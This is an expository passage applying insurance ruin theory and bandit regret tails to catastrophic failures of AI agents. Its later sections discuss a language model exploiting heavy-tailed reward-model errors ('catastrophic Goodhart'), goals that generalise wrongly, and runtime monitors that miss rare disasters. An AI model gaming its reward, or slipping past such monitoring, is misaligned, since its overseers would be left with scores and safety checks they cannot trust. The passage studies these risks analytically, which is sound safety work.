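The numerical comparison uses samples of 50 net losses, which are normal with mean −1 and variance 1, so R = 2. The constants are a = 1, b = 4 and B = 2e⁴, which is twice the true value of E[e^(4Y)]. Each rule's score is the exponent obtained by averaging Lundberg's bound over simulated samples, divided by the target exponent. A score of 1 means the rule just meets the target. The plug-in rule scores below 1. The rule that uses the fact that the losses are normal scores close to 1, and the two-constraint rule scores above 1 because it protects against many more distributions.

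This ordering agrees with the theory, but the comparison is small. It uses one light-tailed distribution, and only 500 simulated samples per run for the two-constraint rule, against 50,000 for the others. Rare unlucky samples can dominate this kind of average, and 500 draws may miss them.

### Adjusting the premium to past claims

So far the insurer has learnt the loss distribution once, set its reserve and never changed its premium. Asmussen (1999), in *On the ruin problem for some adapted premium rules*, studies insurers that adjust their premium continuously. If A(t) is the total of all claims up to time t, one rule sets the premium rate at time t to (1 + θ)A(t)/t, and another uses only the claims from a recent period of fixed length. Compared with a fixed premium, these rules typically give a larger adjustment coefficient when claims are light-tailed and a ruin probability at least as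 large when they are heavy-tailed.

Under the first rule, a claim paid at time s raises every later premium, and by time t the insurer has recovered (1 + θ)ln(t/s) times its cost. With a loading of 20%, it recovers the full cost by the time its age has grown by a factor of 2.3. Claims arrive evenly over the period up to t, so the ratio w = s/t is uniform between 0 and 1, and the new adjustment coefficient solves

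∫_0^1 m(r(1 + (1 + θ)ln w)) dw = 1.

For the light standard example the solution is 0.191, against 0.167 for a fixed premium. The higher value reduces the reserve needed for a very small ruin probability by about an eighth. Ruin from light-tailed claims takes a long run of bad luck, so the higher premiums arrive in time to offset part of it. If all claims are the same size, the integral equals e^r/(1 + (1 + θ)r), and setting this to 1 gives the original equation for R, so adjusting the premium leaves R unchanged.

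The gain is much larger when the insurer does not know its average claim. In the earlier example with a fixed unknown parameter Θ, the ruin probability could never fall below 23%, because that share of insurers always charged too little. A premium of 1.2 times average past claims eventually exceeds expected claims for every value of Θ, so this floor disappears and the ruin probability falls as u^(−3). The remaining risk comes from values of Θ so small that the average claim is comparable with the whole reserve, since such an insurer can be ruined before it has learnt from its claims. The ruin probability falls at this rate because the probability that Θ is below 1/u is of order u^(−3).

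In *Risk models with premiums adjusted to claims number*, Li, Ni and Constantinescu report an exact theorem of Dubey's for an insurer whose unknown claim rate is drawn from a known distribution. The insurer updates its estimate of the rate by Bayes' rule as claims arrive, and charges c times the current estimate. Its ruin probability is the same as in the classical model with a known claim rate of 1 and a premium of c. This is because the estimated rate is the chance per unit of time, given the past, that the next claim arrives, so its total over the wait for a claim always has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The premium collected between claims therefore has the same distribution as if the insurer had known the rate all along.

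This equality holds only on average over the possible claim rates, and only if the insurer's prior distribution is correct. Li and colleagues extend it to latent risks, such as asbestos, which may never produce a claim. Let p be the probability that the claim rate is zero. With exponential claims of mean 1, the overall ruin probability is (1 − p^c) times its classical value, which is 44% lower when p = 1/2 and c = 1.2. But if the risk is real, ruin is 13% more likely than in the classical model, because the insurer charged too little before the first claim.

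Real insurers usually change premiums in steps. In *An adaptive premium policy with a Bayesian motivation*, Landriault, Lemieux and Willmot model an insurer that reviews its premium each time its surplus reaches a new record low and chooses among a few rates fixed in advance. The shorter the time since the previous low, the higher the new rate. Fixing the rates in advance gives an explicit ruin probability for a broad class of light-tailed claims, and a company may find such rates easier to market. Delays in reporting and settling claims complicate any of these rules. *Bonus-malus Systems vs Delays in Claims Reporting and Settlement* (2024) gives recursive formulas for the probability of ruin within a limited time when premiums respond either to reported claims or only to settled claims.

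None of these rules protects an insurer against a single claim larger than its surplus. Under Asmussen's rule, the insurer recovers the cost of a claim only after paying it. Landriault and colleagues' review comes after the surplus hits a record low, and when heavy-tailed claims cause ruin, that low is usually the ruin itself. Dubey's theorem also holds for Pareto claims, but it only gives the insurer the same heavy-tailed ruin probability as one that knows its claim rate.

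Until a large claim arrives, an insurer that bases its premium on past claims can charge too little. If claims are Pareto with mean 1 and α = 1.5, the largest of 1,000 is typically near 50, and the parts of claims above 50 account for a tenth of the mean. The average of past claims is then typically about 0.9, so an insurer that charges 1.2 times that average charges about 1.08, which is a true loading of 8% instead of 20%.

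## Learning algorithms whose own mistakes are heavy-tailed

The insurers in the last section saw every claim, whatever reserves and premiums they set. A learner that chooses among several actions sees only the results of the ones it takes, so an early misjudgement can keep it from gathering the evidence that would correct the mistake. The total loss from such a mistake can have a power-law tail even if each individual loss is small.

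### Bandits, regret and the Lai–Robbins bound

In the multi-armed bandit problem, a learner chooses one of several options in each of T rounds and receives a random reward. Each option's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which the learner does not know. Trying an option that looks inferior may reduce the learner's reward now, but the information could increase later rewards by more. The usual applications are clinical trials and online advertising.

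Regret is the reward that the learner loses by not always choosing the best option. If option i has a mean reward Δᵢ below that of the best, and the learner chooses it Nᵢ(T) times in T rounds, the regret is

R(T) = Σ ΔᵢNᵢ(T).

This regret measures the expected reward lost through poor choices and leaves out chance variation in the rewards. Suppose two options have normal rewards with variance 1 and means that differ by 0.5. Over a million rounds, the regret then lies between 0 and 500,000.

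Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that expected regret must grow at least logarithmically for any consistent algorithm, meaning one whose expected regret grows more slowly than every power of T on every problem in some class. Consistency excludes an algorithm that always chooses the first option and has no regret whenever that option happens to be the best. For a consistent algorithm and large T, the expected number of times it chooses an inferior option i is at least about

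ln T / d(μᵢ, μ*),

where μᵢ is the mean reward of option i, μ* is that of the best option, and d is the relative entropy between the two reward distributions. For normal rewards with variance 1, d(a, b) = (a − b)²/2. In the example, the bound is about 111 inferior choices in a million rounds, or a regret of 55.

Several algorithms attain this bound. One family adds a bonus to each option's average reward so far and chooses the option with the highest total. If rewards have unit variance, the bonus at round t for an option with n trials is roughly √((2 ln t)/n). It shrinks each time the learner tries the option and grows very slowly while the learner tries others.

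### A regret tail of roughly 1/x

Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that algorithms attaining the Lai–Robbins bound have a very heavy regret tail. For normal rewards, among others,

P(R(T) > x) ≈ 1/x

for x between T^γ and a fixed fraction of the largest possible regret, where γ can be any positive number below 1. The symbol ≈ here means that the logarithms of the two sides have a ratio that tends to 1 as T grows, so the theorem gives the exponent but no constant.

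The tail can hardly be heavier if the expected regret grows only logarithmically with the horizon T. If the regret exceeds x with probability p, the expected regret is at least px, so p cannot be much more than (ln T)/x. The regret has the tail of a Pareto claim with α = 1, capped at the horizon, and the mean of such a claim grows like the logarithm of the cap.

Most runs don't show this tail. In the example, Fan and Glynn's central limit theorem gives a regret near 55 after a million rounds, with a standard deviation of about 21. These figures describe typical runs, whose spread grows like √(ln T). The true standard deviation eventually grows at least roughly like √T, because a few rare runs have very large regret.

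The exponent of −1 requires a condition that normal and uniform reward distributions satisfy. Yes-or-no rewards do not satisfy it, and their regret has a somewhat lighter tail. If the two options succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.7, the exponent is −1.34. It approaches −1 as the two probabilities approach each other.

Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extend part of the theory to much broader classes of rewards. They show that a suitable optimal algorithm has a regret tail no heavier than about 1/x when rewards lie within a known range, or when they are heavy-tailed with a known bound on a moment of order above 1. For the second class, Agrawal, Juneja and Koolen (2021), in *Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, had already found an algorithm that attains the logarithmic bound. Heavy-tailed rewards therefore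 need not make the regret tail heavier than normal rewards do, though it is still open whether the tail is as heavy as 1/x in either class.

### How a bad start becomes a large loss

Fan and Glynn's proof compares the real problem with an altered one, in which the best option's mean has been lowered from μ₁ to some value m below its rival's mean μ₂. In the altered problem, the algorithm is right to prefer the rival, and it tries the other option only about ln T/d(m, μ₂) times. In the real problem, the best option can produce the same disappointing rewards by chance. The probability of this falls by a factor of about e^(−d(m, μ₁)) with each trial, so over all the trials it is about

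T^(−d(m, μ₁)/d(m, μ₂)).

If it happens, the algorithm receives the same data as in the altered problem and chooses the inferior option in almost every round. This change of measure is again exponential tilting, applied only to the best option's rewards.

The value of m can vary, and the most likely route is the one with the smallest exponent. The table gives some routes for the example over a million rounds, with probabilities that leave out slowly changing factors.

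| Best option's early average, relative to its rival's mean | Trials before the learner gives up on it | Exponent of T | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 lower | 111 | −4 | 1 in 10²⁴ |
| 1 lower | 28 | −2.25 | 3 in 10¹⁴ |
| 2 lower | 7 | −1.56 | 4 in 10¹⁰ |
| 5 lower | 1 | −1.21 | 5 in 10⁸ |

Disaster is therefore more likely to come from a few terrible trials than from many mediocre ones. The exponent reaches −1 only in the limit as m decreases without bound, so with a gap of 0.5, the chance of disaster after a million rounds is still well below 1/x.

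The bonus formula explains the power law. An option whose average is s below its rival's after n trials stays out of use until its bonus reaches s, at about round e^(ns²/2). Such a bad start has a probability of about e^(−n(s+0.5)²/2), which for large s is close to one divided by the number of that round. The time out of use therefore behaves like the exponential of an exponentially distributed quantity, which has a power-law tail.

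Large regret is unlikely to come from an inferior option that looks too good, because the learner keeps trying that option and its average reward would have to stay too high over many trials. In the example, an average 0.5 above the true mean over 500,000 trials has a probability of about e^(−62,500). Fan and Glynn prove that, given large regret, the inferior options' average rewards are close to their true means.

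A learner can permanently stop trying the better option if its estimates rely entirely on rewards it has already seen. *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal, 2026) gives an example with two options. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 200 with probability 1% and otherwise 0, so its mean reward is 2. In 99% of runs, the first trial of the second option gives 0. If the learner's upper estimate for an option never exceeds the largest reward seen from it, the estimate for the second option is then 0, and the learner never tries it again, however large its exploration allowance.

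### Comparison with the two paths to ruin

Large regret builds up slowly, as in light-tailed ruin. The learner in the example loses an average of 0.5 per round, so a regret of 1,000 takes 2,000 inferior choices. In light-tailed ruin, the bad luck must last throughout the decline, so the probability falls exponentially with the size of the loss. The learner needs bad luck only in the first few trials. Its remaining rewards are ordinary draws from the inferior option, and doubling the loss only halves the probability.

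A bad start resembles the single enormous claim of heavy-tailed ruin, since one brief event accounts for nearly the whole loss. But the claim does its damage immediately and at an unpredictable time, usually after a long period of normal growth, whereas the learner's bad start comes at the beginning and causes little loss by itself.

The closest insurance case is a long bad spell of ordinary claims, but the insurer sees the claims that reveal the spell. The learner prolongs its bad spell because it stops testing the option that would end it, and its rewards look normal for the option it has chosen.

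### When the algorithm's model is wrong

Fan and Glynn show that if an algorithm's bonus is designed for normal rewards with variance σ², but the true variance is σ₀², the probability that regret exceeds x falls like x^(−σ²/σ₀²). A larger true variance makes the tail heavier because bad starts become more common, but the bonus doesn't make the algorithm retry the option any sooner.

If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the exponent is −1/2 and expected regret grows at least roughly like √T instead of ln T. As Fan and Glynn stress, even the slightest underestimate eventually makes expected regret grow faster than logarithmically, but small errors take a very long time to matter. With a 10% underestimate, expected regret grows roughly like T^0.1, which overtakes ln T only after more than 10¹⁵ rounds if we ignore constants.

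Correlated rewards have a similar effect even if the variance is right, because one bad reward tends to lower the next few. If each reward carries over a fraction β of the previous reward's deviation from the mean, the exponent is at least −(1 − β)/(1 + β), which is −1/3 for β = 1/2.

### The price of a lighter regret tail

Fan and Glynn make the regret tail lighter by having the learner explore more. They multiply the logarithm in the bonus by 1 + b, for some positive b, so the learner returns sooner to an option that started badly. For normal rewards, the tail then falls like x^(−(1+b)), and expected regret is 1 + b times the Lai–Robbins bound. With b = 1, the tail falls like 1/x², and the example's expected regret after a million rounds rises from about 55 to about 111. The same change keeps expected regret logarithmic if the true variance is up to 1 + b times the assumed one.

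No algorithm can get this improvement with less expected regret. Fan and Glynn prove that if the chance of regret proportional to T falls at least as fast as T^(−(1+b)) on every problem in a class, expected regret must be at least 1 + b times the bound. The extra regret still seems worth accepting, because doubling exploration changes the exponent, whereas an insurer with Pareto claims that doubles its safety loading only halves its ruin probability.

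A learner has to give up logarithmic regret to get a tail lighter than every power. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, show that for a consistent algorithm the chance of regret proportional to T cannot fall as fast as e^(−T^β) for any positive β. If they replace consistency with the weaker requirement that expected regret be of order √T, up to logarithms, on the worst problem for each T, this chance can fall like e^(−√T), up to constants in the exponent, but no faster. They call such a tail "light", but it resembles the tail of Weibull claims with shape 1/2, which ruin theory classes as heavy.

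*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) gives the full trade-off between expected regret and the probability of large regret. If expected regret on a given problem is allowed to grow like T^β, where T is the horizon, the lowest achievable probability of regret above x is about e^(−x^β). If T is known in advance, a learner can achieve e^(−T^β), even for x well below T, because it can set its exploration for the whole horizon from the start.

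Gupta and colleagues cover the growth rates between logarithms and powers. Their algorithm makes the learner try every option at least g(t) times by round t, where g grows slightly faster than ln t. It needs no information about the scale of the rewards. The table omits constants and logarithmic corrections.

| Exploration | Expected regret after T rounds | Chance of regret above x |
|---|---|---|
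| Just enough for the Lai–Robbins bound | ln T | 1/x |
| 1 + b times as much | (1 + b) ln T | x^(−(1+b)) |
| g(t) forced trials of each option | g(T) | e^(−g(x)) |
| Expected regret of order T^β allowed | T^β | e^(−x^β) |

In every row, the chance of losing x is roughly e^(−R), where R is the expected regret after x rounds. To lose that much, the learner must be misled by every trial of the best option along the way, and more exploration means more such trials.

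For two options with normal rewards, Gupta and colleagues find the exact rate at which the chance of regret proportional to T decays. The chance is about e^(−g(T)Δ²/(2σ²)), where Δ is the gap between the means, and no policy with the same exploration budget can make it decay faster. Such large regret also typically starts with a milder error, in which the best option looks Δ worse than it is for about g(T) trials.

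The constant matters a great deal over realistic horizons. In the example, Δ²/(2σ²) is 1/8. If g(t) is ln t · ln ln t, the learner has made only about 37 forced trials of the best option by round one million, and the probability that their average is at least 0.5 too low is about 1 in 850. The optimised algorithm, whose bonus uses the correct variance, has a far smaller chance of disaster at that horizon despite its heavier tail in the limit. If g(t) is (ln t)², there are about 191 forced trials, and the probability falls to a few in 10¹². This is consistent with simulations by Gupta and colleagues, in which a few very bad runs raised the average regret well above the median on problems with small gaps, and faster exploration made such runs rarer.

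A similar trade-off seems to hold in reinforcement learning, where actions also affect the learner's later situations. Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, replace the usual logarithm in the bonus with K^α, where K is the number of episodes and α is between 0 and 1. Their bound on expected regret then grows like K^α. Their bound on the tail falls like a normal tail up to a threshold and like a Weibull tail beyond it, and a larger α raises the threshold. These are upper bounds, so the actual increase in expected regret that comes with a lighter tail may be smaller.

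### When large regret leads to ruin

Regret measures how far a learner falls short of the best available option, while ruin depends on the learner's reserve. If one option earns 0.7 per round and the other earns 0.2, a learner that keeps choosing the second has large regret but a growing reserve. If every option loses money on average, even a learner with no regret is certain to be ruined.

Large regret exhausts a reserve when the learner keeps choosing an option that loses money. Suppose the best option earns 0.2 per round and the other loses 0.3. If the learner keeps choosing the losing option, a reserve of 300 lasts about 1,000 rounds, by which time the regret is 500. For an algorithm that attains the Lai–Robbins bound, Fan and Glynn's theorem implies that the ruin probability falls no faster than roughly 1/u as the starting reserve u grows. A learner that always chose the better option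 would have a ruin probability of at most e^(−0.4u).

An algorithm designed to avoid ruin can restore the exponential decay. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) studies a learner that must stop when its reserve runs out. The basic policy gives each option its own share of the reserve and drops an option once it has lost that share, so ruin occurs only if every option loses its share. If rewards are −1, 0 or 1, the ruin probability is e^(−R̄u), where R̄ is the average of the options' adjustment coefficients, weighted by their shares, counting as zero any option that does not make money on average. Any policy with a lower ruin probability on some problems has a higher one on others.

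Suppose that one option wins 1 with probability 60% and otherwise loses 1, and the other has the opposite odds. With a reserve of 20, a learner that knows the better option is ruined with probability 1 in 3,300. A learner that splits the same reserve equally between the two options is ruined with probability 1 in 58, and needs a reserve of 40 to lower that to 1 in 3,300. If there are K options and only one is profitable, a learner that splits its reserve equally needs K times the reserve of one that knows the profitable option to have the same probability of ruin.

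Such caution lowers the long-run reward, because the learner may permanently drop the best option after a bad start. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) combines earning reward and avoiding ruin in a single objective, with a parameter that sets the weight on avoiding ruin. Riou and colleagues instead let the learner explore again each time its reserve reaches a new, much higher level, when the reserve is large enough to retest the options it dropped. This raises the ruin probability only slightly, and a learner that survives earns close to the best option's average reward in the long run.

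## What each regime implies for catastrophic failures of learning agents

AI agents can harm other people, whereas the learners in the last section risked only their own reward. These agents, mostly built on large language models, plan how to carry out a general instruction and then act with little supervision, for instance by changing software or moving money. Ruin theory applies to them if the surplus represents the harm that the people affected can still absorb (their margin), a claim represents the harm from one action or episode, and premium income represents recovery. Ruin is then a catastrophic failure, in which harm exceeds the margin.

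*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly models an agent's harms as a random stream of events with random sizes, and calculates their average total. The ruin model adds a margin and gives the probability that harm ever exceeds it. The ruin model's results about margins and precautions are theorems about insurers, so they apply to agents only by analogy, and only as far as four premises hold.

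### Four premises

The model assumes that harms add up on a single scale, but two harms can do more damage together than separately. Deleting a database does little harm if there is a backup, and a corrupted backup does little harm until someone needs it, but together they could destroy a business. An incident may also remove a fraction of the remaining margin instead of a fixed amount, such as when a scandal drives away a fraction of a company's customers. The logarithm of the margin then behaves like an insurer's surplus. Even if the incidents are mild, the failure probability falls only as a power of the starting margin, as it does for an insurer that invests its whole surplus.

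The model also assumes that recovery is steady and that the margin can grow without limit. But restoring a system from a backup only returns it to its earlier state, so the margin probably has a ceiling. Failure is then certain eventually, as it is for an insurer that pays out all profits above some level, and the useful measure is how long it takes. In the standard light-tailed example with a ceiling of 50, failure takes about 150,000 units of time on average, and doubling the ceiling makes this about 4,000 times longer. In the heavy-tailed example with a ceiling of 1,000, it takes about 126 million units, and doubling the ceiling makes this only 8 times longer. Recovery can also stop when people most need it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the terrorism insurance market collapsed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that this collapse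 froze large construction projects until the government stepped in.

The assumption that harms are independent is hard to defend for agents. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a single flaw or attack can cause the same harm in thousands of places. We can restore independence by counting all harms with a common cause as one, as with insurance claims from a single storm. The tail of the distribution of harm sizes then depends on how many copies are running as well as on how much damage each can do.

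Finally, the model assumes that the agent does not change the distribution of its harms. An insurer's claims don't depend on its surplus, but an agent's choices might depend on how close it is to failure. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) calculates the best policy for a reward-maximising agent near irreversible failure. In one example, a safe action adds 1 to the agent's position, and a risky one adds 24 with probability 65% and otherwise subtracts 30. The risky action has the higher average, but the agent avoids it whenever it is within 30 of failure. In another example, the safe action loses 16, and the risky one gains 30 with probability 40% and otherwise loses 50. Here the agent gambles when it is within 16 of failure, because the safe action would make failure certain. An agent in decline may therefore make its harms more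 variable when it is closest to failure.

### Light-tailed harms and certificates for controllers

If the premises hold and harms are light-tailed, the margin shrinks visibly before a catastrophic failure, so monitoring can prevent most failures. Under these conditions, a small increase in the margin also greatly reduces the risk of failure.

Lundberg's argument already has a direct use in machine learning, where the link is a matter of proof and not of analogy. A controller is a program, often a neural network, that chooses a system's next action from its present state, such as a drone's position and speed. To prove that it will probably avoid disaster, researchers look for a certificate, a function V that assigns a number of zero or more to every state. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, start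 from three conditions, where δ is the acceptable probability of disaster:

- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/δ in every unsafe state.
- Until the system reaches its target or V reaches 1/δ, the expected value of V falls by at least some fixed amount at each step.

By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 and never rises on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. If disaster requires the quantity to reach 1/δ, the probability of disaster is also at most δ. For an insurer with starting surplus u and current surplus s, one such quantity is V = e^(R(u − s)). It starts at 1 and exceeds e^(Ru) at ruin, so the ruin probability is at most e^(−Ru). V stays level on average, but replacing R with any slightly smaller positive rate makes it fall on average.

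For very small δ, the certificate has to be steep. If δ is one in a million, V must climb from 1 at the starting states to a million at the unsafe ones. This makes the third condition harder to check, because a computer can check it only on a grid of states and needs a limit on how fast V changes between grid points. Badings and colleagues therefore train a network to represent the logarithm of V, which has to climb by only 13.8. The exponential of the network's output must still fall on average. For the insurer, this logarithmic certificate is the straight line r(u − s), with r slightly below R. Requiring it to reach ln(1/δ) when the surplus is zero gives u = ln(1/δ)/r, which is the reserve rule with r in place of R.

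To find a certificate, one program trains the network and another tries to prove that the network meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the second program returns the states where it failed, and the first uses them to retrain both the certificate and the controller. Badings and colleagues verified controllers this way for success probabilities up to 99.9999%. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) also trains the certificate and controller together, for systems that move continuously under random noise.

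A learner may produce a certificate as a by-product. Many reinforcement learners estimate a value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state, with later rewards counting for less. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a suitable reward, subtracting this function from its largest possible value gives a certificate. The certificate shows that a controller meets its specification, such as returning to a charging station again and again, with probability 1. The theorem applies only to controllers that meet the specification, and it does not give an exponential bound on a small probability of failure.

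The usual assumptions of this research exclude heavy tails. Badings and colleagues assume that random disturbances are bounded. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption and uses a sample of past disturbances to certify safety over a limited number of steps. Its guarantee allows for the chance that the sample is misleading, but it assumes that the bound holds and that disturbances are independent.

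With heavy-tailed disturbances, an exponential certificate can fail to exist because the exponential moments are infinite, which is also why the adjustment coefficient R fails to exist. Other certificates may still exist. For the insurer, one is ψ(s)/ψ(u), the ruin probability at the current surplus s divided by the ruin probability at the initial surplus u. Whatever the claim distribution, this ratio starts at 1, stays constant on average, and equals 1/ψ(u) at ruin. But for Pareto claims, the resulting bound on the ruin probability falls only as a power of u.

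#### Checking a certificate after deployment

A certificate proves something about a model, and the real system may behave differently. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tests for this while the system runs, by placing imaginary bets against the certificate. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each step, bets part of it that V will change by more than the certificate allows on average. It raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 100. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can make wealth grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

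In one example, a robot moves towards a target in small steps and slips backwards a quarter of the time. For a monitor that makes the largest allowed bet, a slip multiplies wealth by 1.75 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.75, which leaves average wealth unchanged. If a slope raises the chance of slipping to one half, wealth typically grows by about 15% per step and reaches 100 after about 34 steps.

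This works well when the change shows up in ordinary steps. But if the real system has a one-in-a-million chance per step of a disaster that the model leaves out, the certificate may be just as invalid, yet the monitor's wealth does not grow until the disaster happens, when an alarm is too late to help.

### Subexponential harms and limits on single actions

If harms are subexponential, the record before failure looks ordinary. The table uses the insurance model to compare three precautions. The review stops half of all harmful actions, regardless of size, and recovery continues at the same rate as before.

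| Precaution | Fall in failure probability, light tail, margin 50 | Fall in failure probability, heavy tail, margin 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the margin | 4,000-fold | 4-fold |
| A review that stops half of harmful actions | 2 billion-fold | 7-fold |
| A limit of 50 on each harm | Practically none | About 10²⁶-fold |

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* reports a similar contrast in its simulations. Reviewing an agent's actions reduces catastrophic harm only in proportion to the share of harms the review catches, while prevention removes it by cutting off the tail of the loss distribution.

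Limits on harm might include a maximum payment, read-only access to important data, or a delay before an irreversible action. The huge figure in the table is correct only if the limit never fails. If the limit fails at random for one large harm in a hundred, it lowers the probability of catastrophic failure only about a hundredfold. The limit must also apply to the whole event, because if a thousand copies of an agent can each do harm of 50 at once, their total can reach 50,000. Limits also often reduce the good an agent can do, so their drawbacks are greater than the table shows.

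### Fixing problems as they appear

Developers commonly improve a system by releasing it and fixing problems as they appear. A thought experiment about a fire insurer illustrates the case against relying on this method when losses have a long tail.

The insurer earns $2.5 million a month, and its claims follow a power law with an infinite mean, so it is bound to go broke. Suppose it now investigates every big fire and prevents that kind of fire from recurring. Fires of different sizes tend to have different causes, so preventing the $5 million fires that happen once a year does not prevent the worse ones that happen once a century. After a few decades, the insurer has eliminated 95% of its fires, but the mean claim is still infinite. It has also lost its warning signs, because it prevented the fires that were frequent enough to reveal a problem.

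Many failures of a complicated system, such as a self-driving car, come from unusual interactions between several parts. A system with 100 parts has about 1.2 billion groups of six. If each group can fail in its own way, and repairing one does not repair the others, engineers cannot wait for every failure to happen and then fix it.

An obvious objection is that losses have limits. A fire insurer can lose no more than the total value of the buildings it covers, so the mean claim is finite. The example's figures also point to a finite mean, because a $5 million fire once a year and a $25 million fire once a decade fit a power law with α of about 1.43. Fires above $5 million would then cost about $17 million a year on average, against yearly revenue of $30 million.

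The argument also holds when the mean is finite and the insurer is profitable, as in the heavy standard example. If that insurer prevented every claim below 100, it would eliminate all but one claim in 130,000 and 99.9% of the expected cost. But with a surplus of 1,000 and the same premium, its ruin probability would fall only sixfold. As earlier examples showed, a limit on losses helps only if it is low compared with the surplus.

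The premise that repairs do not generalise is much more open to doubt. A capable person who is given a task does not need a list of every possible mistake, because they use general knowledge to handle unfamiliar cases and often recognise when a case is too hard. A sufficiently capable AI system might do the same. On this view, an AI system is unlikely to cause a worldwide catastrophe by mistake. It would have to pursue one competently, and a system that competent would also handle unusual situations well.

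But a system's abilities could generalise well while its goals generalise badly, so it might understand a new situation perfectly and still pursue the wrong goal. Better prediction does not by itself rule this out, so the reply is stronger for accidents than for failures caused by wrong goals.

Another reply is that large software companies release programs full of bugs, fix them as reports come in, and still create enormous value. This works when a typical bug does little damage and the failure rate only has to drop below some tolerable level, but it works less well when one mistake can end the business. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty software that sent unintended orders to the US stock market for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost so much money that it could not stay independent.

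The thought experiment therefore shows that if the largest losses have separate causes, a good record of repairs is poor evidence of safety, but it does not show that this condition holds for AI systems.

### When training seeks out the tail

Unlike an insurer, which meets its largest claims by chance, a training process can search for extreme outcomes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the tail determines whether a common safeguard works during such a search. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

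In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers build a reward model that predicts how highly people will rate an answer, and then train a language model to score well on it. The score equals the answer's true quality plus an error. To keep the language model from exploiting the errors, developers usually penalise it for moving far from its original distribution of answers, as measured by the relative entropy between the new distribution and the original.

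The penalty can fail if scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model's scores have the tail of the heavy standard example. If the new model gives an answer scoring above 10,000 one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 15, but its relative entropy with respect to the original model is only about 0.018. If the original scores were instead exponential with mean 1, raising the average by even 10 would take a relative entropy of at least 7.6.

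The reason is much the same as in ruin theory. For a light tail, the way to raise the average with the smallest relative entropy penalty is exponential tilting, which changes the whole distribution and so still incurs a large penalty. For a heavy tail, making one kind of extreme outcome slightly less rare raises the average with a smaller penalty. The general construction gives outcomes above some high level t a probability of k/t, for a fixed k. This raises the average by at least about k, and the relative entropy is at most about (k/t) ln(1/F̄(t)), where F̄ is the original tail. If that tail is heavy, the relative entropy tends to zero as t grows.

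If the errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, the extreme scores can come entirely from errors. A model can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty, even though its answers are no better than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If errors and quality are instead independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the best model's average true quality grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

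The same paper proves a similar result for a simpler procedure that keeps only answers scoring above a threshold. If the errors are subexponential, independent of quality and sufficiently heavier-tailed than quality, the average quality of the kept answers tends to the average over all answers as the threshold rises. This is the single-claim principle with the error in place of the large claim.

Heavy tails make these bad models possible, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under a fixed penalty, both the score and the distance from the original model would grow, which might leave room for quality to improve. They are more worried about training that caps the distance at a fixed limit, because a model could then raise its score more by making rare errors more extreme than by improving its answers.

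#### Tests on reward models

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured the scores that two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most of the distributions looked close to normal. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random text were heavy-tailed, but its scores for text from a language model looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores, and found that producing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a relative entropy of about 13.

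These results are evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models. They do not rule it out elsewhere, because the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts and both models are small by current standards. Scores also combine quality and error, so a light-tailed score suggests, but does not quite prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety either. Gao and colleagues had found in experiments that optimising too hard against a reward model lowers true quality, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because errors depend on quality. In their example, quality has a standard normal distribution, and errors occur only for answers with quality between −1 and 1. Very high scores then come almost entirely from errors on these middling answers. The average quality of the top-scoring answers tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues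 say, because the better middling answers are more likely to reach the highest scores. Either way, quality stops improving.

Bounding the reward prevents the heavy-tailed problem, but it can also remove an agent's incentive to reduce the size of its largest losses. Real trading profits are heavy-tailed, for example, and a bounded trading reward would be the same for every loss past the bound.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

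Writers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, often picture a catastrophe as one event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's description of it as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms from AI build up until they pass a critical threshold. People usually treat many of these harms as matters of ethics or social policy.

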